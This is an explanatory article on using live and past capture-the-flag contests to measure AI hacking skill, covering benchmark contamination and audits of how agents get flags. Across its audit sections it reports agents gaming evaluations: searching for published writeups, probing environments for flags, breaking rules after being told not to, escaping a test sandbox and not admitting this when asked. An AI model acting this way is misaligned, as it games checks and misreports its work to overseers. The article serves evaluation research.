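# Live hacking contests with new challenges as tests of AI hacking skill

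## Capture-the-flag contests and the test suites made from old ones

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contest, teams solve security challenges within a time limit. Each challenge hides a secret string, the flag, which a team submits to prove it has solved the challenge. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to the hacker convention DEF CON in 1993. Students and professionals use the contests for training. Since about 2023, researchers and AI companies have also used the challenges to measure how well language models can hack.

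Most of these measurements reuse challenges from contests that have ended, and the solutions are usually on the web. They may be in a model's training data, or the model may find them during the test. A live contest is a CTF still in progress, whose challenges have no published solutions yet. It can test the same skills without that problem, but its results are harder to repeat and compare.

### How a contest works

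In the most common format, known as Jeopardy style, every team works on the same fixed board of challenges. Each challenge has a short description and usually some files, such as a program, its source code, recorded network traffic or a disk image. Some also give the address of a server that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. Harder challenges earn more points, the team with the most points at the end wins, and organisers often break ties by speed. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each, for a total of 7,700 points.

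The same categories recur from contest to contest. In cryptography, the solver gets a flawed encryption scheme and has to recover the message or the key. In reverse engineering, the solver gets a compiled program without its source code and has to work out what it does. Web challenges present a site with a security hole, such as a form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the solver feeds a running program input that it mishandles, such as text longer than the memory set aside for it, until the program carries out the solver's instructions. In forensics, the solver looks for hidden or deleted data in a damaged file, a memory dump or a network recording. Most contests also have a miscellaneous category for everything else.

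Contests vary widely in difficulty. Tang and colleagues place picoCTF, a contest for school pupils, at the easy end, followed by university events such as New York University's CSAW, and then the DEF CON contest for experts.

In an attack-defence contest, teams protect their own systems while breaking into their rivals'. Other events are purely defensive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has entered Claude in several kinds of competition, including a collegiate one in which teams defend vulnerable networks against live attackers. Results in these formats depend partly on what the opponents do. In a Jeopardy-style contest, by contrast, every team faces the same fixed set of problems, and a few lines of code can check each answer. This is a large part of why the makers of AI tests have drawn on Jeopardy-style contests.

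### From file to flag

An invented reverse engineering challenge called Bakery can serve as an example. Its description reads "The safe opens only for the baker". It comes with a single file, which is a compiled program, and the address of a server that runs the same program.

The player first runs the program at home. It requests a password and rejects every guess. The player then opens the file in a decompiler, a tool that turns machine instructions back into something close to source code, and finds the code that checks the password. That code shifts each letter entered three places forward in the alphabet and compares the result with a stored word, "eulrfkh". Shifting those letters three places back gives "brioche". The player connects to the server, types "brioche", and gets back the text flag{fresh_at_five}. Pasting that text into the contest's website earns the points. The player needs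 the server because organisers commonly keep the real flag there and put a dummy flag in the files they hand out.

Real challenges are longer but often have the same structure. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes one from a Hong Kong contest, in which a website protects its flag with a password and one-time codes. The files given to players reveal that the username and password are both "admin". A second file checks the one-time codes with a loose equality test, which accepts the bare value "true". A player who notices both weaknesses can log in and collect the flag.

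In either case, nearly all the work is finding the weakness. Someone who has been told to shift the letters back by three can finish in a minute, and anyone who has already seen the flag can submit it without any hacking skill.

### Writeups

After an event, players publish writeups explaining how they solved challenges, often including the exact commands and, at the end, the flag. Writeups help players learn, which is why people enter the contests, and a team that spent a night on a challenge without solving it wants to know what it missed. A good writeup also earns its author some standing in a community that values prestige. Zhang and colleagues note that the first team to solve a challenge gains prestige as well as extra points or prizes. Many organisers also release the challenge files with their own solutions.

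Writeups are posted on CTFtime, a website that tracks contests worldwide, in public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and on players' own blogs. The supply is large and keeps growing. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) counted 192 online contests on CTFtime for January to August 2025 alone. Beginners can learn from these writeups for free, but the writeups also reveal the answers to old challenges that someone might want to use as tests. Anyone with a search engine can find them, and any company that gathers web pages as training data can collect them.

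### Three static suites

A static suite is a fixed, reusable set of challenges, usually taken from past contests. Static suites are appealing because the organisers have already written the challenges, human teams have already shown how hard they are, and any laboratory can run the same set on any model. The three main suites date from 2023 and 2024.

The first of these test suites was InterCode-CTF, which Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues built from 100 picoCTF tasks in 2023 and described in *Language Agents as Hackers*. Two of them solved each task on the picoCTF website, rebuilt it in an isolated test environment and solved it again there. This took six hours for the whole set. The tasks are easy, and took the people who assembled them an average of 3.5 minutes each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 40 of the 100.

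Shao and colleagues built NYU CTF Bench from 568 CSAW challenges. They kept 200, from the qualifying and final rounds of 2017 to 2023, after checking by hand that each one still worked. GPT-4 did best of the five models they tried, and its results by category add up to 10 challenges solved out of 200. Old challenges are hard to maintain because they depend on software that has since changed. Lee and colleagues, who used the suite later, counted 210 problems and found 26 that needed repair or correction, including some with missing files.

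Cybench is the smallest of the three and was the hardest at its release. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 tasks from four contests aimed at professionals: 17 from an event by the company Hack The Box, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from GlacierCTF and 2 from the Hong Kong contest. They recorded the fastest human team's time on each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The eight models originally tested solved between 5% and 17.5% of the tasks without hints, and none solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

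The suites differ in make-up as well as in difficulty:

| Category | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 19 | 52 | 16 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 51 | 6 |
| Web | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| Forensics | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| General skills or miscellaneous | 33 | 24 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 40 |

A Cybench score therefore largely measures skill in cryptography and hardly tests binary exploitation. An InterCode-CTF score depends heavily on general skills, such as finding a piece of text in a file.

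In choosing contests for Cybench, Zhang and colleagues rated the candidates partly on whether they came with writeups, and on how detailed and complete those writeups were. A test maker needs proof that a challenge has a solution, and a written one makes it possible to confirm that the rebuilt version works. But the same criterion favours challenges whose answers are well documented in public.

Current models can solve nearly all the tasks in at least two of the suites. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents solved 81 of the 85 InterCode-CTF tasks tested. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of 35 Cybench tasks in all ten trials. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the strongest models.

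### How a model takes the test

A language model on its own only produces text, so to attempt a challenge it has to work as an agent, issuing commands and reading their output in a loop. Zhang and colleagues describe the loop in three steps. At step *t*, the model reads its memory, *m*(*t*), and writes a response containing an action, *a*(*t*), typically a command for a Linux computer. The surrounding software executes the command and captures the output, *o*(*t*). It then adds the response and the output to the memory, which becomes *m*(*t*+1), and the loop starts again. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit.

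That surrounding software, called the harness, supplies the model's tools and instructions and sets the limits. In the main Cybench experiments, the harness allowed 15 rounds and kept only the opening instructions and the last three rounds in memory. Such choices affect the score, so a score reflects the harness as well as the model. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o an interactive terminal in place of single commands, its score fell from 17.5% to 10%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%. With 40 tasks, the fall is three challenges and the rise is only one, so the rise may be chance. InterCode-CTF provides better evidence that the harness matters. Turtayev and colleagues started from the best version of their agent, which solved 81 tasks, and changed one element at a time. The number solved dropped to 77 when they cut the limit from 30 rounds to 10, and to 73 when they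 went back to the suite's original way of reading the model's commands.

The trace is the full record of what an agent did and saw in one run. Yang and colleagues print a short one, for a forensics task in which the agent has a disk image and the name of a text file somewhere on it. The agent unpacks the image, makes sure that a forensics toolkit is installed, lists the disk's partitions, searches for the file name, prints the file and submits the flag it finds there. A reader can see from this trace that the agent did the work. While building Cybench, Zhang and colleagues found a run in which the agent had instead pulled the flag out of cached data left over from setting up the task. The flag was correct, so the score alone would not have shown that the agent hadn't solved the challenge. They changed the set-up so that this could not happen again.

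A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. If a challenge and its writeups appeared after that date, the model cannot have learned the solution in training. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they picked contests from 2022 to 2024 for Cybench. Nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023, which was past the cutoff of most of the models they tested. But the newest challenges became public in March 2024, so a model with a cutoff in 2025 may have been trained on solutions to all 40 tasks.

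An agent may also solve a challenge once and fail it the next time under identical conditions. Testers therefore often allow several attempts, each from a fresh start, and report pass@k, the share of challenges solved in at least one of *k* attempts. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of five challenges. It solves the first challenge all three times, the second and third once each, and the last two never. Five of its 15 attempts succeeded, so the usual estimate of its pass@1 is 33%. But it solved three of the five challenges at least once, so its pass@3 is 60%.

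The gap can be wide. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 20%, the chance of solving the challenge within ten attempts is 89%. In practice the gain tends to be smaller, because there are some challenges an agent can't solve however often it tries. Turtayev and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks with one attempt and 53 with ten.

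Published scores are calculated in different ways. Shao and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded, which is pass@5. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents on Cybench, averages over three runs and allows up to three flag submissions in each. Those submissions are guesses within a single attempt, so they do not make the result a pass@3.

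All of these scores count correct flags. In a contest among humans, with challenges that nobody outside the organising team has seen before, a correct flag is good evidence that a team found the weakness and exploited it. On an old challenge, the flag could also have come from a writeup that the model read in training or found during the test, and Lee and colleagues have caught agents finding writeups during tests.

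## How published solutions enter scores on old challenges

A published solution can raise a model's score through recall or lookup. In recall, the model uses something it learned about the challenge in training. In lookup, the agent finds the solution or the flag during the test, either on the web or in the test environment. Cutting off internet access stops the agent from finding a writeup online but doesn't prevent recall. A training cutoff before the contest rules out recall, but an agent with internet access can still find writeups.

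The invented challenge Bakery can illustrate both. Suppose that the day after the contest, a player posts a blog writeup that explains the three-letter shift and ends with the flag. A year later, someone puts Bakery in a test suite.

### Recall: what the model learned in training

Between the contest and the test, a company gathers web pages, including the blog post, to train a new model. Training adjusts the numbers that determine the model's output so that it predicts text of this kind slightly better, but it doesn't store a copy of the page. Passages that appear on many pages tend to affect the model more than those that appear on one. In the test, the name and description of the challenge match the opening of the writeup, so the model may continue as the writeup did. At the extreme, it writes out the flag. Or it may retain only that the password is a word with its letters shifted, try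 that first, recover "brioche" and collect the flag from the server. The scorer counts the challenge as solved in both cases, even though the model never had to find the weakness.

Writeups make good training material, and researchers have used them deliberately. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected writeups from CTFtime, discarded any without a flag they could verify, and kept 6,188, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 contests. One language model then played the contestant while another used the writeup to simulate the computer's replies. The researchers trained other models on 9,464 of these simulated sessions. The largest they trained from Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, improved from 22.0% to 33.4% of challenges solved across InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. They had left out writeups from the contests behind those suites, so the gain should reflect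 better technique rather than knowledge of the answers. A developer who collects web pages in bulk without such a filter trains on both the techniques and the answers.

Researchers also train models on the old challenges themselves. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes turning 658 of them into working environments, after removing three that were also in the test suites. Training on 486 successful runs in these environments raised the same Qwen3 model's score on the three suites by 11.6 percentage points.

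The CTF-Dojo study also measured how much writeups help an agent. The researchers found matching writeups for 150 of the 658 challenges and deleted the flags from them. Six models then attempted all 658 challenges, both with the available writeups in their instructions and without any writeups. All six did better with the writeups, and the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. The small model Qwen3-14B had the largest relative gain, 64%, going from 12.9% of the challenges to 21.1%. DeepSeek-V3-0324 gained least, going from 30.4% to 33.9%.

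These averages understate the value of a writeup because they include 508 challenges that had none and were the same in both conditions. If the 49 additional solves all came from the other 150, writeups turned failure into success on about one in three of them. The agents were not given the flag, so they still had to write the code and carry out the attack. A model that read a writeup in training will usually remember less of it than a model that has the text in its instructions. One in three is therefore better treated as an upper limit on how much remembering a method could help models like these than as an estimate.

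Showing that models do recall old challenges is harder. Turtayev and colleagues tried in 2024, with models that have long since been replaced. They suspected recall because their results on InterCode-CTF were far better than those of earlier, somewhat similar agents. An agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo had also occasionally produced flags for unrelated tasks when it was stuck. So they asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and allowed it 12 turns. It got nine tasks right, seven of them within two turns. Two of those seven were the same task listed twice, so it got eight distinct tasks right.

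Turtayev and colleagues took the seven quick answers as a sign that the tasks were simple. That is plausible, since a task for school pupils may only require decoding a short text, which a model can do in its first reply. But a model that remembered the flag would also give it in the first reply, so the test could not distinguish easy tasks from memorized ones. A run on Task 16 was more suggestive of memorization, because the agent went to a web address belonging to Task 54 and returned the flag for that task. The address most likely came from the training data. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of InterCode-CTF, but maintained that the improvements from better agent design were real. Lee and colleagues later told agents to use no pre-trained knowledge of the assignment, and the number of solves on NYU CTF Bench fell by 29%, though such an instruction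 may also discourage a model from using what it legitimately knows.

Some evidence, however, suggests that recalling published solutions does little to raise scores. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 150 cryptography challenges from past contests, 85 of which had official solutions online. If recall mattered much, the models should have done better on those 85, but by the published counts all 17 did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, solved 47% of the challenges with official solutions and 68% of the rest. Across all the models, the rates were 27% and 42%.

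Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination did not meaningfully inflate the results. Their comparison of challenges with and without public official solutions is weak evidence for this, because they did not match the two groups for difficulty, and organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to challenges that few teams solved. Players have probably also posted writeups for many of the 65 challenges without public official solutions, which would help a model just as much. Still, the models failed most of the challenges whose official solutions were public, so they can't have memorised most of those solutions.

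### Lookup: what the agent finds during the test

An agent can look up a solution as long as the writeup is online during the test. With a command line and an internet connection, it reads the description of Bakery, searches for the names of the challenge and the contest, and finds the writeup on a blog. It downloads the page, searches the text for "flag{" and submits the result. This takes only a few commands, none of which interacts with the program the player is supposed to break.

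Human players search the web throughout a contest to read up on a type of attack or check how a tool works, so searching is not in itself suspect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) judged an agent's searches by what it was looking for. The paper accepted a query such as "RSA padding oracle attack" as research. It counted a query as cheating if it contained the word "writeup", or the name of the contest along with details of the challenge, even if the search returned nothing.

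Two of their traces show what an agent can gain from a writeup. Claude Opus 4.8 had spent about 37 messages taking apart a program from GlacierCTF 2023 when it remarked that the task was complex and came from a known contest. It searched for the challenge, downloaded the organisers' collection of writeups, opened the solution script and submitted the flag it found there. In the other trace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter in a web challenge from Hack The Box, then searched for a writeup. The writeup showed that a doubled slash in the address would get through. Sonnet then carried out the attack on the server and obtained the flag, but it had failed to find the weakness without the writeup.

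The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, made the first systematic count on Cybench. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman report that in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, the agent solved the challenge by using flags or walkthroughs it found online. CAISI attributes three of the four cases to GPT-5 and the other to o3, both OpenAI models, and found none among nine other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The agents had no dedicated search tool and reached the web through ordinary commands.

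The 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failed runs and runs by the nine models with no such cases, so GPT-5's own rate was almost certainly higher. Four cases at 0.3% imply about 1,150 to 1,600 logs in total. CAISI calls the 0.3% a lower bound because its reviewing tool, which is built on a language model, may have missed cases.

The same review found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag without using the internet, because someone had accidentally included it in a configuration file the agents could access. All 14 models in that part of the review also tried at least once to guess a flag from words in the challenge description, but none succeeded.

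Agents look up solutions far more often when they have search tools and no rule against using them that way. Lee and colleagues nearly doubled an agent's score on NYU CTF Bench, from 12.59% to 24.07%, by adding web search. Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models search tools and ran each once on Cybench's 23 tasks of medium difficulty. Of the 506 runs, 210 produced the correct flag, and in 78 of those 210 (37.1%) the agent had searched for a solution or hunted for the flag in its own test environment. Only one model never tried either, and it solved none of the tasks.

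Kouremetis and colleagues overstate the effect of shortcuts when they describe scores as inflated by up to five times. They base this on GPT-5.4, which got 10 flags but only 2 of them in clean runs, yet a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the challenge without it. They also ran the tasks with an instruction to solve each challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. With that instruction, GPT-5.4 got 11 flags, 9 of them cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 flags, 8 of them clean, to 20, all clean. Differences of four tasks or fewer may be chance, since each task was run once, but there is no sign that shortcuts gave these two models many flags they could not have got without them.

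Published solutions inflated scores most on some harder tasks, where the models had the least ability of their own. When the instructions did not forbid lookup, 22 models captured 20 flags on three cryptography tasks, and every flag came from a run in which the agent had searched for a solution or probed for the flag. Under a stricter instruction, with automatic failure as the penalty, the same models captured only four flags on those tasks, and none came from a clean run.

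Instructions reduce lookup of solutions but do not eliminate it. Under the stricter instruction, the number of flags from runs with forbidden behaviour fell from 78 to 11, but eight models still produced at least one such flag. In one of these runs, Qwen 3.6 Plus noted that it should not read a writeup it had found. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it fetched a writeup and used the numbers in it to get the flag.

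### Attempts to break the rules

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured a wider range of behaviour. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI counts an action as cheating if the agent takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it falls outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. Examples include searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

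The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models:

| Model | Share of runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model made 475 runs, so the highest rate corresponds to 67 runs and the lowest to 37. AISI regards the rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to review the runs may have missed some attempts.

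The rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, so they do not measure how much scores rose. AISI says its staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in them. Testers who rely only on automatic flag-checking lack that assurance.

Asking the models about their conduct does not help much. When AISI did so, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that in 87% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning for the action in question. Agents can also sometimes escape a closed test environment. *AI Safety* (2026) recounts OpenAI's report that agents had broken out of one while looking for solutions to a set of challenges called ExploitGym.

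### Tracing each flag to its source

The audits described so far look for suspicious actions in a trace. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead examined where each correct flag came from. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, a Hack The Box collection and a small suite called CTFTiny. All six used the same harness, with a limit of $3 per attempt. The study covers 1,435 attempts, five fewer than one per model for each challenge.

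The auditing tool CTF-Abacus breaks each trace into steps. A language model labels each step with a phase of an attack, from gathering information to exploiting the weakness. The tool then finds the first step that genuinely attacks the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the flag comes from the target after a genuine attack, the tool records a genuine solve. If the flag comes from the target without one, the tool treats the flag as exposed. A flag from an outside source, such as a website, counts as looked up. If the flag first appears in the model's own reasoning, a person examines the case.

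Two AI models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled all the traces, and most of the published results use Claude's labels. As a check, security researchers judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the flags that appeared without a demonstrated attack.

Milner and colleagues tried a simpler check that sorted flags by the command that had produced them, but it could not distinguish supported flags from unsupported ones. It marked as suspicious 28.2% of the flags with a genuine attack behind them and 29.0% of those without. A command that prints all the readable text in a program, for example, can be legitimate analysis in one run and expose a flag left in plain sight in another.

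After setting aside 47 runs that they could not evaluate, Milner and colleagues had 1,056 correct flags. Their published shares and totals give this breakdown:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share of 1,056 |
|---|---|---|
| From the target, after a genuine attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| From the target, with no demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Derived in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
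| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up in an outside source | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked in the run, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

A derived flag is one that the model worked out in its reasoning without running anything that confirmed it. For example, a model might decode "eulrfkh" as "brioche" without running any code. Milner and colleagues count 171 flags, or 16.2%, as unsupported, excluding derived flags.

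According to the study's summary, trace-verified attacks account for 62% to 87% of correct flags, depending on the suite. Cybench has the lowest share of the four suites. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in the model's reasoning, the model derived 115 and recalled 9. Recalled flags make up 7% of that group but less than 1% of all correct flags.

Milner and colleagues also recalculated the models' scores, counting only flags obtained through a genuine attack. They report that scores fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, depending on the model. These figures fit the totals only as percentage points, because the 286 flags obtained without a genuine attack make up 27% of correct flags but about 20% of attempts. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean the models stayed in the same order. With six models, a few close scores changing places can lower the correlation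 that much.

### Why the audits disagree

These studies put the problem at anything from under 1% to over a third, largely because they count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Solutions owed to material found online | All Cybench logs | At least 0.3% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Correct flags from runs with any search for the solution or probing for the flag | 210 correct flags | 37.1% |
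| AISI | Runs with any attempt to cheat, successful or not | 475 runs per model | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Milner and colleagues | Flags recalled or looked up | 1,056 correct flags | 1.6% |

Two of the studies measure lookup as a share of correct flags, but Kouremetis and colleagues report 37.1% and CTF-Abacus reports 1.6%. Kouremetis and colleagues supplied search tools and counted every search for a solution, including those that returned nothing useful. CTF-Abacus counts a lookup only when the flag itself first appears in the outside source. Under that rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read about the doubled slash and then attacked the server, would be counted as solving the challenge without lookup. So 37.1% probably overstates the share of flags that agents got through lookup, and 1.6% understates the share they got with help from published solutions.

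### Badly built challenges

An unsupported flag may also point to a fault in the test. In the CTF-Abacus results, flags exposed by the target outnumber recalled and looked-up ones by nearly nine to one. Such exposure is a flaw in how the test was built, whether or not anyone has published a solution. All six models got the flag from one Cybench task, robust-cbc, without the intended attack. When Kouremetis and colleagues ran the same task under their stricter instruction, none of 22 models got the flag, so the leak was probably in the copy that Milner and colleagues used rather than in the original challenge.

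However, Milner and colleagues found only five challenges that exposed the flag to all six models, which can account for at most 30 of the 151 exposed flags. In the remaining cases, some agents may have found the flag by accident while others solved the challenge. The judge may also have failed to recognise an attack. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial challenges an exploit can look like a shortcut, and that even a human reviewer can't always tell them apart. In an easy forensics task, the intended solution may be just to find the right file and print it.

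Other challenges have the opposite problem and can't be solved as intended. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 12 InterCode-CTF tasks because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available. While preparing Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues found faults in 6% of the challenges in the three main suites, and 17 of the 340 still could not be set up after repairs.

Such faults can push an agent towards a published solution. In a Cybench run that Milner and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack, and instead found the flag in a writeup in the contest organisers' public repository. A run like this can add an undeserved point to the score, but it does not show whether the model could have carried out the attack, because the task could not be done as set.

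### The recall that a trace cannot show

The count of nine recalled flags out of 1,056 may understate how much recall matters, because it includes only cases in which a model produced a remembered flag without first getting it from the target. In one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro was working on an easy InterCode-CTF task that required it to download a small program and run it with its help option. After the download failed repeatedly, the agent stated that the challenge was well known and wrote out the correct flag.

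If the download had worked, the model would probably have run the program, seen the flag and submitted it. CTF-Abacus would have recorded a genuine solve, even though the model already knew the flag. The recall came to light because a fault in the test kept the model from solving the challenge the usual way. Nobody knows how many of the 770 solves recorded as genuine began with a similar memory.

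It is even harder to detect when a model remembers a method. A model that has read about Bakery and immediately tries shifting the letters leaves a trace with the right analysis, a working script and a flag from the server, but so might an experienced player who has never seen the challenge. The model may not mention the writeup in its reasoning, and it may be unable to distinguish its memory of this challenge from general knowledge of ciphers. The nine cases are therefore a lower bound on recall, and the traces can't establish an upper bound.

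If a model remembers a useful writeup for a share *r* of the challenges in a suite, and each memory raises its chance of success by *g*, its score rises by *r* × *g*. The CTF-Dojo experiment suggests that *g* could be as high as about one third when the model has the full method but not the flag. If we assume *r* is 30%, the score would rise by up to roughly 10 percentage points. The model would get the extra flags through real attacks on the target, so an audit of the traces would count them all as genuine.

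## What a newly written challenge rules out and what it leaves open

If a challenge is written after a model's training ends, the model can't have memorised the solution, and an agent can't look up a writeup that nobody has posted. The case for live contests rests on these two points. Anthropic gives the first as a reason for entering Claude in contests, noting that the challenges are new to every competitor. Both points hold only if organisers and players keep the solution to themselves. Even then, an agent may have solved the challenge without finding the weakness the organisers had in mind.

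### The argument from dates

A model cannot have learned a challenge's solution in training if its training ended before the solution became available to anyone besides the organisers and the teams that had solved the challenge. If the run also takes place before then, the agent cannot find the solution online either. In the Bakery example, the solution became available the day after the contest, and both the training and the test came later, so the model could have learned the solution in training or found it online. In a live contest, training ends before the run, and the run takes place before the solution becomes available, so neither is possible.

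In a live run, the tester also doesn't have to trust a company's stated training cutoff. A model has to exist before anyone can enter it, so *T* always comes before *R*, and a solution that is still unpublished at *R* was also unpublished at *T*. This matters because companies report their own cutoffs and outsiders can't verify them, as *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out. A company could change this order only by retraining the model during the event, and Anthropic considers several days too short for that. A tester who runs the same challenges a month later has to rely on the stated cutoff again and also block the web.

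Everything then depends on *P* being as late as the tester believes. That requires four things:

- The challenge is new, not a reworked old one.
- No version of it became public before the event.
- No team has passed on the flag or the method.
- Nobody posts a writeup before the run ends.

Organisers do reuse ideas. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues, 2015) describes a challenge that appeared in picoCTF in both 2013 and 2014. It used a Caesar cipher, the letter-shifting scheme in Bakery. The 2014 version had new flags and random shifts, so a flag remembered from 2013 would have failed, but a 2013 writeup would still have explained the method.

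A challenge can also leak before the event, for instance if an organiser develops it in a public code repository or enters it into a chatbot, since the chatbot's maker may later train on the conversation. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* that the CSAW organisers used ChatGPT to confirm that a language model could solve five challenges for a beginners' class. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million test samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through their websites. Chatbot leaks pose little danger to a live contest held soon afterwards, because a company would have to train and release a new model before the contest.

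Leaks during the event are better documented, thanks to an experiment at picoCTF 2014, a 12-day contest with 3,185 eligible teams. For 10 of the 66 challenges, the organisers prepared 100 versions with different flags and assigned them to teams at random. A team that submitted a flag from another version had almost certainly copied it. Burket and colleagues found that 460 teams, or 14%, submitted such a flag at least once. They could trace about three quarters of the cases, 71% of them to another team at the same school and the rest to publicly posted flags.

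Two of the public leaks would have been easy for an agent to use. Five days into the contest, a player began posting solution videos on YouTube, and wrong submissions of one flag shown in them rose sharply. Another player asked for help on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the replies eventually included the decrypted message and its flag. That post accounted for 47 of the 56 cases of copying on that challenge.

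These players were mostly beginners in a long contest, and Burket and colleagues suspect that copying is less widespread among experienced players. An agent can't overhear classmates, so private sharing matters only if its human operators pass on what they hear. Public posts are the greater risk for an agent with web access, and that risk grows with the length of the contest and the number of people who have the flags. According to CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, picoCTF 2026 lasted ten days and had 14,286 participants.

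Contest rules commonly forbid such leaks. Hackclub FERI's *Rules*, for example, prohibit sharing flags or hints and posting writeups before the contest ends. But the organisers of LakeCTF, a Swiss university contest, concede in *The no-LLM policy* that determined players can get round rules against flag sharing and outside help. An organiser of BYUCTF, another university contest, writes in *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026) that the bans covered flag sharing, duplicate accounts and forbidden use of AI.

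Giving different teams different flags, as picoCTF did, is still the best check on copying, and contest software such as rCTF can now give every team its own. This exposes a team that submits another team's flag, but it doesn't detect a team that copies the method. For example, a team that learns from another to shift the letters back by three can obtain its own flag. A tester can reduce this remaining risk by running the agent in the first hours of the event and searching its trace for pages about the contest.

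### Five kinds of contamination

Even if the solution stays secret, a model may have other information that helps it get the flag. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination by what the information is about and when the model gets it. They count information as contamination only if it lets a model score by some means other than the skill the test is meant to measure.

| Type | What reaches the model | Does a new, unpublished challenge prevent it? |
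|---|---|---|
| Direct | The challenge itself or its solution, through training | Yes |
| Derivative | The material from which someone built the challenge, through training | No |
| Temporal | A later event that settled the question, through training | Yes, if the event came after the cutoff |
| Distributional | The general pattern of such challenges, through training | No |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Only online, and only until someone posts it |

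Direct contamination is the kind of recall that Bakery's writeup makes possible. It includes paraphrases and translations of a challenge as well as exact copies. According to Angulo and colleagues, a private test set eliminates only this type of contamination.

Derivative contamination arises when an organiser builds a challenge on a published vulnerability. Suppose an organiser writes a small website that uses a flawed version of a programming library, and the library's maker has already published a warning and a fix. The website is new, but a model may have read the warning and several explanations of how to exploit the flaw. Cryptography challenges can have the same problem when their solution is an attack from an academic paper. In the BYUCTF organiser's experience, such challenges are useless against agents, which find the right paper at once.

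Angulo and colleagues list cybersecurity among the fields in which derivative contamination is endemic, because test makers need answers that someone has already documented. This reason applies more to tests built on real vulnerabilities than to contest puzzles. A puzzle's writer can invent the flaw, as in Bakery, so that there is no source document for a model to have read.

Temporal contamination is rare in CTFs because the organiser normally fixes the answer when writing the challenge, so it doesn't depend on later events. It can occur in forensics challenges, where an organiser might give players the log files from the first hours of a real break-in in 2023 and ask how the attackers got in. If investigators published the answer in 2024, a model trained in 2025 may have it in its training data, even if the question is new. A challenge based on an undisclosed flaw avoids this problem during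 the contest, but not for models trained after the flaw is disclosed.

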